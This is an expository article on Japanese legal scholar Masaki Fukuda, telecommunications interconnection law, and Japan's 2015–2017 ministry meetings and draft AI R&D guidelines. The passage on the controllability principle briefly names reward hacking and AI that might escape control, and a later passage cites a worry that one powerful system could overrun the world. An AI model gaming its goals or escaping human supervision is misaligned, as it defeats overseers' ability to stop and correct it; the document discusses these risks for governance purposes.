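# Masaki Fukuda on law and governance for Japan's AI network society

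## From telecommunications law to the idea of AI networks, up to mid-2016

Masaki Fukuda (福田雅樹, born 1970) is a Japanese scholar of telecommunications law and a professor at Osaka University who also writes on the law of artificial intelligence. He starts from the premise that most AI systems will take in data from other machines over a communications network and send results back the same way. He therefore treats the AI system, the network and the other machines as a single "AI network" and asks what law it needs. On this view, AI raises some of the same questions as telephone companies did, such as who may connect to whom and at what price, in addition to whether a single system is safe.

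The idea of AI networks developed partly in Fukuda's own field and partly in expert meetings held from 2015 by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications ("the ministry"), which regulates telecommunications. The reports of those meetings are collective texts, and Fukuda did not sign them.

### Career

Fukuda has a doctorate in interdisciplinary information studies from the University of Tokyo. According to the author note in Fukuda, Hayashi and Narihara (2017), *AIがつなげる社会* ("The Society That AI Connects"), a book he co-edited, he had headed the research department at the ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy and was by then a professor at Osaka University's law school. His entry in KAKEN, the public database of Japanese research grants (*福田 雅樹*), lists him as an associate professor in science and engineering at Waseda University in fiscal years 2011 and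 2012 and an invited researcher there in 2013. It lists him at Osaka's law school in 2018 and 2019 and at the university's centre for ethical, legal and social issues from 2020.

Neither record dates the ministry post. KAKEN has no entry for Fukuda between 2013 and 2018, so the post may fall in that gap, but the author note shows only that he had left it by November 2017. The dates matter because the institute's research department was the secretariat of the ministry's AI meetings. If Fukuda headed the department in 2016, he probably contributed to unsigned papers, but without dates this is a guess.

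### Access to other people's networks

A telephone line is of little use if it reaches only one company's customers. Japan's Telecommunications Business Act therefore requires carriers to accept other carriers' requests for interconnection, with some exceptions. A carrier may refuse a connection that would threaten its own service, unduly harm its interests, go unpaid, or require building work that is extremely difficult technically or economically. If talks stall, the minister can order the two sides to negotiate and can rule on details of the terms. Carriers that own a large share of the lines into homes and offices face stricter rules on what they charge.

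A duty to connect does not by itself set the price. Suppose a network owner charges rivals 80 yen to use a line and sells its own service over the same line for 90 yen. A rival with 20 yen of other costs loses 10 yen on every customer if it matches that price, even though the owner has never refused anybody a connection. Lawyers call this a price squeeze. From 2011 to 2013, Fukuda led a grant project at Waseda on how general competition law, as opposed to telecommunications law, should deal with price squeezes. KAKEN lists two talks from 2012, one on the American rules and one on the tests for when a squeeze is illegal. He gave the second at the ministry's institute.

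General competition law may be of limited use here. Sato and Ishioka (2017), in *接続取引に対する独占禁止法の適用* ("Application of the Antimonopoly Law to Connection Dealings"), examined SoftBank's suit for an injunction against NTT East and NTT West, the dominant regional carriers. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the suit, and the judgment became final in July 2014. They concluded that interconnection rules sometimes protect the market power they are supposed to erode, and that using competition law to correct this is extremely difficult in Japan.

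Fukuda also studied competition beyond lines and exchanges. With Shuya Hayashi, a competition lawyer at Nagoya University, he published a two-part study of information and communications platforms in the university's law journal in 2013 and 2014, 115 pages in all. Hayashi later sat on the ministry's expert meeting on AI. The project summary *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究* ("Social-Science Research toward a Competitive Ecosystem around AI Networks") lists the pair's 2017 book as that project's result.

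Fukuda returned to the interconnection duty in April 2018 with a five-year grant, listed in KAKEN at ¥2.47 million. The project came after his first work on AI, but it is his most detailed account of what a duty to give access requires. In his final report, *電気通信設備の接続に関する一般的制度から導出される実体規範に関する研究* (2023, a study of the substantive rules that follow from the general law on connecting telecommunications equipment), he sought to establish what the duty obliges a carrier to do, what the ministry's power to order a carrier to improve its conduct adds, and what a legislator might learn from both. He had few precedents to draw on. When he applied for the grant, the ministry had never issued such an improvement order over interconnection, and he knew of only one published judgment on the meaning of the duty, from the Tokyo District Court in June 2014 (very probably the SoftBank case).

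He read the duty as having three parts, which come due in order:

- to negotiate an interconnection agreement, including its details;
- once the details are settled, to sign the agreement and keep it in force for the period requested;
- once the agreement exists, to make the connection and maintain it for that period.

This duty is stronger than the one others had found in the law. The Tokyo court held that the law requires carriers to conclude and maintain an agreement, and does not regulate the act of connecting itself. Ishioka had argued that it requires only negotiation. Fukuda argues against both mainly from the Act's wording. It uses "connection", "agreement" and "negotiation" as separate words, and the duty is to accept a request for connection.

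He then asked what a rejected carrier could do in court. On his reading, refusing to negotiate without a valid exception is presumptively a civil wrong against the carrier that asked, since the Act protects that carrier's interests as well as the public's. But a court could not order the talks, because a judgment cannot specify how people are to negotiate. If the two sides have settled every detail and one then refuses to sign, Fukuda thought a court could order it to consent. Other measures would not work, because the fine for defying an improvement order is at most ¥2 million, and striking the carrier off the register would make the connection impossible. The argument is careful but narrow in reach, since a carrier that keeps talking and never agrees on terms does not break the duty to sign, and the rejected party has to go to the minister.

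The report ends with the question of who should owe the duty. When the legislature created it in 1997, it applied only to carriers that needed a permit to enter or leave the market, and they owed it in return for special privileges in building their networks. An amendment of 2003 extended the duty to all carriers. Fukuda wrote that this broke the link between duty and privilege and seemed to leave only a restriction of rights. He called for a review of which carriers, or which facilities, the duty should cover. The same question applies to a similar duty for AI services, which Fukuda came to want for the socially necessary ones.

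### The ministry's AI meetings

The ministry began with a study group on the future of "intelligent" information and communications technology, led by Jun Murai of Keio University. The group reported on 30 June 2015. Most members did not expect machines to match people by 2045 in a world built around human bodies and human society, but they thought machines could surpass people in the longer term. The group asked for principles for research and development, and for studies of AI's effects and risks.

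A second group took up that request. According to the slides *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016) ("On the Expert Meeting on AI Networking") from the ministry's institute, the ministry announced the group on 27 January 2016, and it first met on 2 February, under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, to look ahead to the 2040s. Its original subject was the impact of intelligent technology in general. At the first session the members decided to concentrate on AI connected in networks, and at the second they changed the group's name to match.

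Their interim report of 15 April 2016, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* ("The Wisdom Network Society Opened Up by AI Networking"), defined AI networking as building and upgrading communications network systems that contain AI. The members expected it to pass through four stages, each with its own dangers.

| Stage | What the members expected | Risks they expected to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each AI supports people on its own, often over the internet | Cyberattacks, accidents, crime, loss of privacy, harm to consumers, opaque algorithms |
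| 2 | AIs form networks with each other, and parts of society adjust automatically | Unintended events as many kinds of AI mix on one network; the earlier risks grow |
| 3 | AI networks draw out people's latent physical and mental abilities | Manipulation of consciousness; new privacy risks from brain data |
| 4 | People and AI networks coexist | Loss of control over highly autonomous systems; manipulation of democratic processes |

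They also sorted the risks into ten kinds, in two groups. Four are failures of function, covering security, the communications network, opacity and loss of control. The other six are harms to rights and legal interests, covering accidents, crime, consumers, privacy, human dignity and autonomy, and democracy and the institutions of government. The members called the list illustrative and admitted that accidents belong in both groups. For risks whose probability nobody can estimate, they recommended working through several scenarios and revising the judgment as knowledge grows.

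Their goal was the Wisdom Network Society (智連社会, WINS). The report defines "intelligence" as the function of analysing data, information and knowledge to produce more of them, which a machine can have, and "wisdom" as the human ability to deal with things by using intelligence. In the Wisdom Network Society, people live alongside AI networks and link their wisdom through them, so that people, things and events coordinate across distance in every field. The goal comes with eight principles. Three are to be expected in any such document (dignity and autonomy, transparency and controllability, and a say for those affected), and three concern local communities, global problems, and coordination between physical and digital space. The other two are closer to telecommunications policy: everyone should have the chance to use AI networks, and the networks should be supplied through fair competition.

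The report's list of immediate tasks shows the same background. Some members warned that in the first stage data would pile up in the clouds of large platform companies, and that in the second a company might refuse to let other AIs connect to its own, or let them connect only on worse terms. The report proposed watching the markets, securing interoperability, smoothing negotiations between parties who want to link their AIs and, if necessary, providing a way to settle their disputes. Improvement orders also came up, as a measure to keep in reserve. These measures are close to those in the Telecommunications Business Act. The report cites a presentation by Hayashi for the market-watching part and does not mention Fukuda. One member, Jitsuzumi, asked in the title of a presentation whether the analogy with the telecommunications industry holds. The report also includes the view that rules set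 in advance for platforms should be minimal.

The members' forecasts have held up less well. They expected AI capable of natural conversation around 2030, several years later than it arrived. They also estimated that AI networking would add ¥121 trillion to Japan's annual output by 2045, but they based this on interviews with as few as five experts per industry, whose answers implied anything from ¥44 trillion to ¥188 trillion.

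Two weeks after the interim report, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented its proposed principles for AI research to a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, the first step towards the ministry's later draft guidelines for developers. The final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* ("Impacts and Risks of AI Networking"), followed on 20 June 2016. It added an analysis of risk scenarios for robots, lengthened the list of tasks from 14 to 20, and gave the smoothing of coordination its own heading. Its main addition to the idea of the Wisdom Network Society was that people, not AI networks, should stand at the centre. The fourth stage describes a state in which people and AI networks coexist, while the Wisdom Network Society describes what people do by mastering those networks. A footnote describes a difficulty with this ideal: if AI networks link people seamlessly, their ideas of happiness may become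 more alike, which fits poorly with a society that leaves each person to pursue happiness individually.

### The four terms

Fukuda defined the terms more precisely in a December 2018 talk under his own name, *AIネットワーク化が浸透する社会における法と経済* ("Law and Economy in a Society Pervaded by AI Networking"). A navigation app that exchanges data with cars and traffic signals can illustrate them, though the example is not his.

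An **AI system** is a system that implements AI. In the example, it is the software on the app company's servers that predicts traffic and picks routes.

An **AI network** is a single system made up of that AI system, the communications network connected to it, and the other systems that people use in coordination with it over that network. In this example, it includes the route software, the mobile network and the internet, the drivers' phones, the cars and the signals. The other systems need not contain any AI. If the city runs the signals with its own AI and the two sets of equipment operate as a unit, they also form a single AI network.

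**AI networking** is the process across society in which AI networks form, become more advanced and come into wide use. One car that exchanges data with one traffic signal is at most an AI network, while AI networking is the spread of such links until drivers, delivery firms and road planners rely on them. This definition adds wide use to the 2016 one, which covered only building and upgrading the networks.

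An **AI network service** lets other people use the functions of an AI system over a communications network, free or for a fee. The driver who opens the app is using one. Fukuda expected most people to use AI through a provider's system rather than one they had set up themselves, so the terms on which providers grant access matter a great deal to him.

Fukuda's definitions change what counts as a fault. If a signal sends wrong data, or a carmaker stops sharing its data with the app, the driver may get a bad route even though the route software works perfectly. A test of the software alone would find nothing wrong, but under Fukuda's definition the fault lies inside the AI network. The definition also leaves the network's boundaries unclear, because almost anything online can exchange data with almost anything else, and his only condition for merging several networks into one is that people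 use them as a unit. A lawyer who wanted to attach duties to an AI network would still have to specify which of its many owners bears them.

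## The draft guidelines for AI developers, 2016–2017

Japan proposed international guidelines for AI developers at the meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Japan's minister, Takaichi, handed out a list of eight principles, each with a one-line explanation: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. She asked the G7 countries to lead a discussion on turning them into guidelines for research on AI that can join a network. These would be modelled on the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. The other ministers supported her.

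Sudoh, the chair of the expert meetings, described her proposal as one for a non-binding and non-regulatory framework in his opening address to a ministry forum in March 2017. He explained that the framework had to be international because an AI network can immediately cause benefit or harm across borders, while the effects of an unconnected AI system are mainly local.

In October 2016 the ministry set up the Conference toward AI Network Society, again under Sudoh. It first met on 31 October. Its secretariat wrote a long paper on the choices to be made and revised it at least twice in two weeks. The last version, the issues paper of 28 December 2016, was open for public comment until 31 January 2017. The forum followed on 13 and 14 March, and in July the conference published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines as part of its annual report. The draft's full title includes the words "for international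 discussion".

The secretariat phrased nearly everything in the issues paper as a question to the members, so its contents are only proposals. The secretariat planned for the OECD to adopt the result as a recommendation containing advice to governments, with the principles for developers as an annex. It could therefore keep the principles voluntary and still suggest new laws in the advice to governments.

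### Who and what the guidelines would cover

The secretariat defined a developer as anyone who researches or develops AI, including anyone who combines several AIs into one that works as a unit. It defined a user as anyone who runs or receives an AI network built on somebody else's AI, from a person at home to a company that sells an AI network service.

A company can be both a developer and a user. Suppose a firm buys speech recognition software, combines it with its own translation software and sells the result as an online interpreter. It is a user in its dealings with the speech company and a developer in its dealings with its customers. If it had bought the whole interpreter from another company and only put it online, it would be just a user, and the guidelines for developers would not apply. The secretariat proposed a second set of guidelines for such providers and for end users, which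 later became the AI Utilization Principles.

One member, Maruyama, objected that development and use are inseparable in machine learning, because a system's behaviour changes with the data its users feed it. The secretariat kept separate guidelines for development and use but described them as complementary.

The draft did not define AI, since researchers disagree about the definition and the technology was changing. Another member, Nishida, accepted this but asked for some account of which AI the guidelines covered, and the version of 28 December proposed to describe the features that such AI has in common. The guidelines covered AI that can connect to a communications network. According to the version of 15 December, an AI that can join any network can reach the internet through it, so its risks can cross borders. Countries therefore have a reason to agree on how to handle those risks,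 but little reason to do so for AI that cannot join a network. The test applies whatever the AI does, because even a very specialised system can acquire new uses when other systems work with it.

This test excludes very little. The 2016 expert group had observed that the great majority of AI could technically be connected to a network. More importantly, the secretariat exempted research in a closed laboratory with no link to an outside network, out of respect for academic freedom. Developers were to be ready to comply by the time they connected the system or put it to practical use, whichever came first.

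The members also had to decide whether to have common guidelines, separate ones for fields such as medicine or transport, or both. Four members who spoke on the point, Shimpo, Hirano, Nakanishi and Kurosaka, wanted both. Shimpo reasoned that the guidelines had to deal with both general-purpose and specialised AI. The conference would write the common guidelines, and the people working in each field would decide whether they needed their own. A field's guidelines could make an exception where a common principle did not suit a particular use.

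### Making the principles effective

The draft purpose clause called the guidelines a non-binding framework, so developers needed another reason to follow them. The secretariat suggested that governments could attach conditions based on the principles to the AI they buy and the research they fund, and could arrange the market so that buyers prefer AI that meets the principles.

Under the plan for the market, developers could volunteer their AI for assessment by an independent body, which would certify AI that met the principles. If certified AI then harmed somebody, the law would reduce the user's liability. This would give users, such as a shop buying a delivery robot, a reason to choose certified AI, and developers a reason to seek certification. To ensure that victims were still compensated, the developer or service provider would take on a suitable share of the liability, possibly through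 insurance.

Uncertified AI could stay on the market. The secretariat thought it wrong to object when buyers chose such a system for its price or functions, because that choice promotes competition.

Under the plan, a maker that volunteers for certification may take over liability that would otherwise fall on its customers, and it could avoid this by not volunteering. The secretariat did not discuss this weakness. Certification would then pay only if the extra sales were worth more than the extra liability. The secretariat suggested that insurance premiums could depend on whether an AI met the principles, which would help, but it did not estimate the extra sales or the extra liability.

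Hori, a member, suggested relying on the market and wanted guidelines that makers would profit from following. He compared AI research to cryptography, which governments had been unable to suppress. Mitomo, the vice-chair, pointed out that sellers of AI know far more about it than buyers do. Ohya agreed with Hori in general but warned that leaving matters to people's choices could harm minorities and violate human rights. He asked the conference to separate the interests that people may trade off from those they may not.

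The secretariat took up Ohya's point. For rights that should not be traded off, it proposed that the OECD advise the authorities in each field to consider legislation. It also proposed studying a change in the burden of proof, so that a third party injured by an AI would no longer have to prove how the AI had gone wrong, and the provider or developer would be held responsible instead.

The secretariat did not reject law altogether, but it called new regulation premature for two subjects, the links between AI networks and the promotion of their benefits, because the technology was in its infancy. It said that until harm became clearly likely, governments should watch developments, share what they learned and deal with disputes as they arose. The two subjects are the ones closest to telecommunications law, where Japan already had a binding interconnection duty.

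### The nine principles

The eight Takamatsu principles became nine when the secretariat added collaboration. The table gives them in the order of Sudoh's March 2017 address, with the content the secretariat proposed in December. The July text has the same nine but lists safety ahead of security.

| Principle | What it would ask of developers |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Help AI networks to connect and work with one another |
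| Transparency | Make it possible to check and explain what the system does |
| Controllability | Keep the system under human control |
| Security | Protect the system against intrusion, physical attack and accidents, and make it work as intended |
| Safety | Avoid danger to the life and body of users and third parties |
| Privacy | Protect private life, personal data, secret communications and biological data |
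| Ethics | Respect human dignity and autonomy, and prevent discrimination learned from biased data as far as technology allows |
| User assistance | Give users timely information, real choices and controls that are easy to operate |
| Accountability | Explain the system, its benefits and its risks to users and others affected |

**Collaboration** draws most on the idea of AI networks. The secretariat wanted developers to consider which parts of their systems should be able to connect, which should follow common standards, and what information they should disclose so that others could link to them. Some of this came from Hayashi, Fukuda's co-author, who asked for standard data formats and a way to settle terms between parties who want to link their systems. He also raised standard-essential patents, which any company following a technical standard has to use. The owner of such a patent can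 keep a rival out of the network by refusing a licence, even if the rival's equipment is compatible.

Under the principle, developers should consider compatibility but need not accept requests to connect. The secretariat came closest to an interconnection duty in its ideas for the second set of guidelines, where it suggested that providers should not discriminate unfairly in whom they serve, link with or license. Jitsuzumi, who had earlier questioned the analogy with telecommunications, asked that companies remain free to refuse a link on security grounds, as carriers can.

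Members also argued over where to put the principle. Shimpo thought the order would send a message, and Kobayashi noted that Europeans emphasise ethics. The secretariat compared a list that began with transparency and controllability, which are problems peculiar to AI, with one that began with collaboration, which is not peculiar to AI. It leaned towards the second because the guidelines were about AI networks, not AI alone. Sudoh's list in March began with collaboration.

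**Transparency** would apply only to AI that could endanger life, health or other important rights, or that people use for major decisions about individuals. The secretariat divided a system's behaviour into its inputs and outputs, its communications with other systems, and its judgments. It included communications because a fault in an AI network may come from another system's message. Developers should make sure that others can check the inputs, outputs and communications, but they need only try to make judgments checkable, because nobody could fully trace how a deep learning system reaches its results. They should also try to have the system's behaviour explained. The records would have to be kept somewhere, and Yuasa asked who would pay for this and how it would affect privacy.

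In the version of 13 December, developers were to do what was technically and economically feasible. Two days later, the wording became what was reasonable in the technical and economic circumstances. The second standard is easier to meet, since a feasible measure can still cost more than it is worth. Maruyama had warned that strict transparency requirements would hold back development and had asked for "reasonable transparency", so the change was probably a response to him.

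**Controllability** calls for work before and after release. Developers should first check that the system is formally consistent and that it does what people actually want. The secretariat named several dangers to look for:

- reward hacking, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designer did not intend;
- use for a purpose the designer did not plan for;
- changes made by users or others;
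- unexpected results when many kinds of AI mix on one network.

The last of these can arise even if each AI passes its own test. Kurihara gave a related warning that swarms can behave very differently from their individual members.

If an AI is likely to escape control, or if the likelihood is unknown, the developer should test it in a laboratory with no outside connection before releasing it. After release, people or other trustworthy AI should be able to supervise it, stop it, disconnect it and repair it. Itakura pointed out that an emergency stop can itself cause an accident and asked for a procedure for handing control back to people. Kuze, another member, doubted that anyone could guarantee control but thought something had to be done. This principle became slightly firmer during drafting. The mid-December versions raise the question of whether laboratory tests and supervision might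 be called for, while the version of 28 December proposes that developers "should" ensure them.

**Safety** would cover AI that can endanger life or body. Developers should reduce the danger at its source, for example by limiting a robot's strength or speed, and add devices that monitor it. Developers of systems that have to decide whom to protect first, such as a self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision, should explain to users how they designed that decision and why. The 13 December version limited this last provision to robots and other machines with moving parts, but the 15 December version dropped the limit so that it would also cover software that ranks patients for treatment. Because a fault can pass through a network from software to machines elsewhere, the secretariat asked developers to pay particular attention to dangers that arise when robots and AI link up across digital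 and physical space.

### Objections

The main objection was that the guidelines would burden developers and slow research. Jitsuzumi did not want them to restrict developers. He argued that nobody could foresee how AI would develop, so the conference should settle only basic principles and leave the details to later generations. Maruyama wanted a limit on developers' liability, since they do not choose the data that users feed into their systems. Ohya objected to asking AI to follow ethical principles laid down in advance. He argued that people cannot do this either, and that demanding it of AI would hinder its development. He thought the principles should aim to prevent cases in which someone is harmed and nobody is responsible.

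Other members took the opposite view. Tanizaki objected to relieving developers by placing heavy liability on users. Iwamoto thought that once AI networks became part of society's infrastructure, only AI that met a certain standard should be allowed to connect, which would amount to a licence to join.

The secretariat gave way on some points. When Itakura asked it to put academic freedom at the front of the guidelines, it agreed to mention academic freedom among the guidelines' basic ideas. It also withdrew an example, included in the versions of 13 and 15 December, that would have treated the user of certified AI as not negligent when the AI went wrong. Jitsuzumi then told the conference that users of such AI should bear their share of the risk, and in the version of 28 December the secretariat replaced the example with the question of what conditions a user should have to meet.

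Maruyama did not get the limit on liability he had sought. The secretariat listed harm from bad data that an AI learns during use as a subject for the second set of guidelines, but its plan for certified AI would still have moved liability from users towards providers and developers.

A non-binding text also did not fully answer Jitsuzumi's worry about restricting developers, because a laboratory that depends on public grants can hardly ignore conditions attached to them, even if a company can ignore a voluntary principle. Sudoh nevertheless maintained in March that the governance of AI networking should generally be non-regulatory and non-binding, to protect research and fair competition. In a later article on AI and human co-evolution, Sudoh, who chaired the conference and so was not a neutral judge, wrote that delegates from many countries at OECD and UNESCO conferences had rated the guidelines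 highly.

### Fukuda's part

The versions of 13 and 28 December name the research department of the ministry's institute as the secretariat but do not name the people who wrote them. Without dates for Fukuda's time as head of the department, it is only a guess that he was responsible for the paper. The papers attribute dozens of remarks to named members and none to Fukuda, but an official in the secretariat would not normally appear among the members.

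The proposals closest to Fukuda's field are credited to Hirano, who asked the conference to take up interconnection and interoperability, and Hayashi, who asked for the work on standards, patents and coordination between parties. Hayashi and Fukuda were co-authors and probably discussed these questions, but the drafts do not show which ideas, if any, came from Fukuda.

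## Fukuda's own account of the legal problems, 2017–2019

Between 2017 and 2019 Fukuda published a co-edited book and three articles on AI networks under his own name. The first article listed on his Osaka University profile, on the prospects and problems of AI networking, appeared in 2017 in the journal of Japan's society for information and communication research. The second, a 32-page survey of AI networking's social, economic, ethical and legal problems, appeared in Nagoya University's law journal in June 2018. The third, also listed there, was published in 2019 and relates the benefits and risks of using AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. In a December 2018 talk in Kyoto, he explained his argument, from why AI systems connect to the terms on which people should be able to use them.

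### The 2017 book

Fukuda edited *AIがつなげる社会*, subtitled "Law and Policy in the Age of AI Networks", with Hayashi and Satoshi Narihara, an information lawyer who was then a senior researcher at the ministry's institute. The Tokyo publisher Kobundo published the 389-page book in November 2017. It has a general part, followed by parts on research and development; the circulation and use of data; privacy and security; the basic rules of society; and human beings in the age of AI networks.

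The contributors work from scenarios of how people might use AI in the near future and ask what law or policy each would call for. The summary of Hayashi's research project mentions upheaval in employment, the constant collection of personal data, the use of AI in elections, and the allocation of rights and liability when robots are involved. The ministry's expert group had used the same method in 2016. According to the National Diet Library's record, Fukuda's opening chapter is followed by a discussion of scenario analysis by Itakura, Ema, Kurosaka, Nakanishi and Narihara. At least three of these five had taken part in the ministry's conference. Narihara also wrote the chapter on principles for AI research. The book is therefore better read as a development of the ministry's work than as an independent check on it.

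Fukuda's chapter covers the governance of AI networking and the law and policy needed for the Wisdom Network Society. Hayashi's project summary includes a scheme on the same subject, which probably follows the chapter, although the summary does not credit it to Fukuda. The scheme's preconditions are innovative research on AI systems and fair competition in supplying AI systems and AI network services. Under the scheme, governance should promote the sound growth of AI networking, increase its benefits and reduce its risks. Its purposes are to protect users' interests and to keep risks from materialising and spreading to third parties and society, and so to bring about the Wisdom Network Society.

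This scheme is unusual in treating competition as something AI networking needs. A market with a single dominant provider would lack it even if the provider had never harmed anyone.

A Chinese edition followed in 2020 from the Social Sciences Academic Press. Its subtitle replaces "law and policy" with "ethics and law".

### Whether AI network law is a field

In July 2017, four months before the book came out, Narihara asked a study group on information and communications law the more basic question of whether a field of AI network law can exist at all. His handout was titled *ＡＩネットワーク法の可能性と課題* ("The Possibility and Problems of AI Network Law").

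The question goes back to a dispute about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared cyberlaw to a "law of the horse". He argued that courts decide the many cases about horse sales, kicks and veterinary fees under ordinary contract and tort law, so a course that collected them would teach no principle of its own. Lawrence Lessig replied that cyberspace does teach something general, because the design of software regulates people alongside the law. Ryan Calo later made a similar argument about robots, which have bodies, behave in ways nobody programmed, and affect people as if they were social beings.

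Narihara asked whether AI has a comparable feature, and whether lawyers should look for it in AI itself or in AI networking. For AI itself, he suggested the law should focus on how outputs and programs change through learning. Most of his open problems would fit under existing headings, such as personal data, copyright, product liability and criminal negligence. Those that fit less well include how AIs from different makers are to connect and work together, and how to reconcile the rules for physical things, where safety has come first, with the rules for information, where freedom has come first. A self-driving car that takes instructions from the internet comes under both sets of rules. He also asked whether an AI might one day hold rights and duties itself, as a company does, and noted that human rights are hard to extend to machines because they rest on the dignity of the individual.

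The handout does not answer the question, but Fukuda's talk the following year provides a basis for an answer. He argued that connection changes both the value and the danger of an AI system.

### The talk of December 2018

The talk was part of an international symposium on ethics in an age of "AI Technology Civilization". RIKEN, a large public research institute in Japan, held the symposium in Kyoto on 15 and 16 December (RIKEN, 2018). Fukuda, a visiting researcher at RIKEN, chaired and opened the roundtable on law and economy.

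Fukuda began by distinguishing two meanings of "ethics" in discussions of AI. The first is how human beings should live once they have AI, which was the subject of the symposium and a matter for philosophers, anthropologists and educators. The second is how people should behave when developing or using AI. Rules of conduct for developers and users merge into law and policy, which he thought underlie and shape the whole civilisation. A philosopher who asks how people should live with AI therefore has to know who will have access to it and on what terms.

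Fukuda next explained why most AI systems end up connected to a network. Every AI system takes in data, processes it and produces a result. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, improves with more data, so owners of these systems want as many data sources as they can get, and a network is the simplest way to get them. He accepted that some systems would work alone. His argument establishes only a tendency, because a developer can train a system on a large dataset and then run it on an unconnected machine.

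Fukuda divided the resulting links into three kinds:

- links between AI systems and ordinary systems, which were already spreading fast in 2018;
- links among AI systems, or among whole AI networks, which he expected next;
- links between AI networks and the human body, including the limbs, the sense organs and the brain.

As these links spread, he expected people to deal less with each other directly and more with each other's AI agents, and sometimes to let the agents deal with one another.

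He also distinguished the benefits to users from the gains to society. A user benefits when a network adjusts products or services in real time to data from elsewhere. For example, a delivery firm could reroute its vans as traffic changes. Society gains when such benefits lead to new kinds of business, or when manufacturers turn into service companies and the boundaries between industries disappear. The distinction matters for policy because a network may serve its users well while its owner keeps out competitors, which prevents the new businesses from appearing.

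### Opacity, loss of control and conflict

The risks in Fukuda's talk start with systems that keep learning while in use. Such a system changes its behaviour in response to users' input, and he described the change as irreversible. Even its developer may then be unable to predict, understand or check what it does (opacity), or to steer it (loss of control).

Connecting AI systems adds risks, and the ministry's experts had already warned about mixing many kinds of AI on one network. Fukuda pointed out that users also differ in skill and often supply data without noticing. Errors or bias in one system's data can show up in another's output. A user may neglect an update, an intruder may get in, or somebody may deliberately manipulate the output. People also lose track of the data they have handed over, and those who receive it may use it in unexpected ways. Fukuda stressed that several of these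 causes can combine.

Networks can also have conflicting purposes, which makes them hard to coordinate. Suppose one network routes lorries to save time and another sets traffic signals to keep lorries away from a school. Both can work as designed and still defeat each other's purpose. Makoto Nagao, an emeritus professor at Kyoto University, raised the same problem in slides on the ministry's website. He asked whether AI systems with different or competing goals would cooperate, fight or bargain strategically, and warned that in a bad case one powerful system might overrun the world. Fukuda's version is more modest and easier to act on, because coordination can fail without any one system becoming dominant.

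### Network effects

A network effect is the gain to each user as more users and systems join. It can be direct, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one. In an indirect effect, more shoppers on a marketplace attract more sellers, who make it more useful to the shoppers. Kazuyuki Motohashi (2020), an economist who reviewed the research on digital platforms, writes that direct effects occur mainly among consumers and indirect effects between consumers and producers.

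Fukuda applied the idea to AI networks, where each newly connected system may benefit the people already on the network as well as its own users. A network of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs (this calculation is not Fukuda's), so going from 10 systems to 100 increases the number of possible links 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950.

Risk grows in the same way, which Fukuda called a negative network effect. Suppose, again for illustration, that each link has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of passing on a serious fault, independently of the others. With all 45 links, the chance of at least one fault in a year is about 4 per cent. With 4,950 links, it is over 99 per cent, even though each link is as safe as before. These figures show only how quickly opportunities for benefit and harm increase, because real links differ in value and danger, and many pairs of systems have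 no reason to connect.

One user's carelessness can also harm others through the same links. The 2016 expert group included harm to consumers among its ten kinds of risk. A similar list of ten on Fukuda's later university profile instead includes the risk from users' own lack of skill, with the example of a person who fails to install updates and so damages other people's rights as well.

Learning systems also have a data-driven network effect. More users supply more data, the data improves the system, and the better system attracts more users. If two speech recognition services start out equally good and one happens to sign up more customers, it collects data on more accents, makes fewer mistakes and draws customers from the other. Fukuda called this loop a tendency and did not estimate its strength. The effect weakens where extra data no longer makes much difference, or where a rival can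 buy or generate the data it needs.

He welcomed both effects for their benefits, but warned that they could concentrate the market and the data in a small number of AI networks, particularly general-purpose platforms. The number of links needed also favors concentration. If one of 100 systems is a platform and the other 99 connect only to it, 99 links are enough for every system to reach every other, whereas linking every pair directly would take 4,950. But this arrangement also lets the platform's owner decide who may join, and a fault in the platform can affect everyone at once.

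### Three aims and a claim to access

Fukuda proposed that law and policy should aim to increase society's gains from AI networking, secure public acceptance of it, and include everyone, with sustainable development as the ultimate goal.

Much of the work of increasing AI's benefits has to be done field by field, because a benefit in medicine differs from one in farming. Laws written before anyone relied on AI's output also need adjusting. But Fukuda thought lawyers needed a general analysis as well as a separate one for each field, because industries merge and risks spread from one field to another.

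He described acceptance as making sure that people do not shun AI networking because of its risks. This is an odd way to introduce safety, since a government could also pursue acceptance by persuading people to worry less. The tasks he derived from it are more reassuring, because he wanted to curb harm in the first place and set up arrangements to limit the damage once a risk has materialised and spread. People in his circle were already discussing the subject. *The Research Project of Information and Communication Law* (2018), a short piece printed immediately before his Nagoya article, uses self-driving cars to discuss society's acceptance of AI.

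Fukuda argued for inclusion because he expected more products, services and public systems to be designed on the assumption that people can use AI networks. A person who cannot use them would then lose the ability to take part in society. He concluded that people need access on appropriate terms to the AI networks and AI network services that are most socially necessary. In his account, users' interests lie in everyone being able to use the AI network they want, safely and without anxiety, on affordable and fair terms that reflect its functions and cost. He also thought policymakers had to protect fair competition because of the danger of concentration.

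This is an argument for a right of access, although Fukuda presented access as a policy task and did not draft a right. He did not specify who would have to provide access, how a court would enforce it, or who would decide which services are necessary.

### The comparison with telephone networks

Fukuda did not mention the interconnection duty in the talk. The comparison is a natural one given his other research, and it helps show what his claim would require.

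The owner of a large AI network, like a large carrier, can hurt others just by refusing them access. A company that sells both access to its AI system and an app built on that system could also create a price squeeze. Fukuda's reference to cost resembles the way regulators judge what carriers charge. Like carriers, AI providers would need the freedom to refuse a link on security grounds, which Jitsuzumi had already requested at the ministry's conference.

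The comparison with interconnection is weaker on who holds the right, because carriers owe interconnection to other carriers, while Fukuda was concerned with the people who use AI. His claim is closer to universal service, the principle that everyone should be able to get basic telephone service at an affordable price wherever they live. A basic AI service is harder for legislators to define than a basic telephone service, since what counts as adequate changes from year to year.

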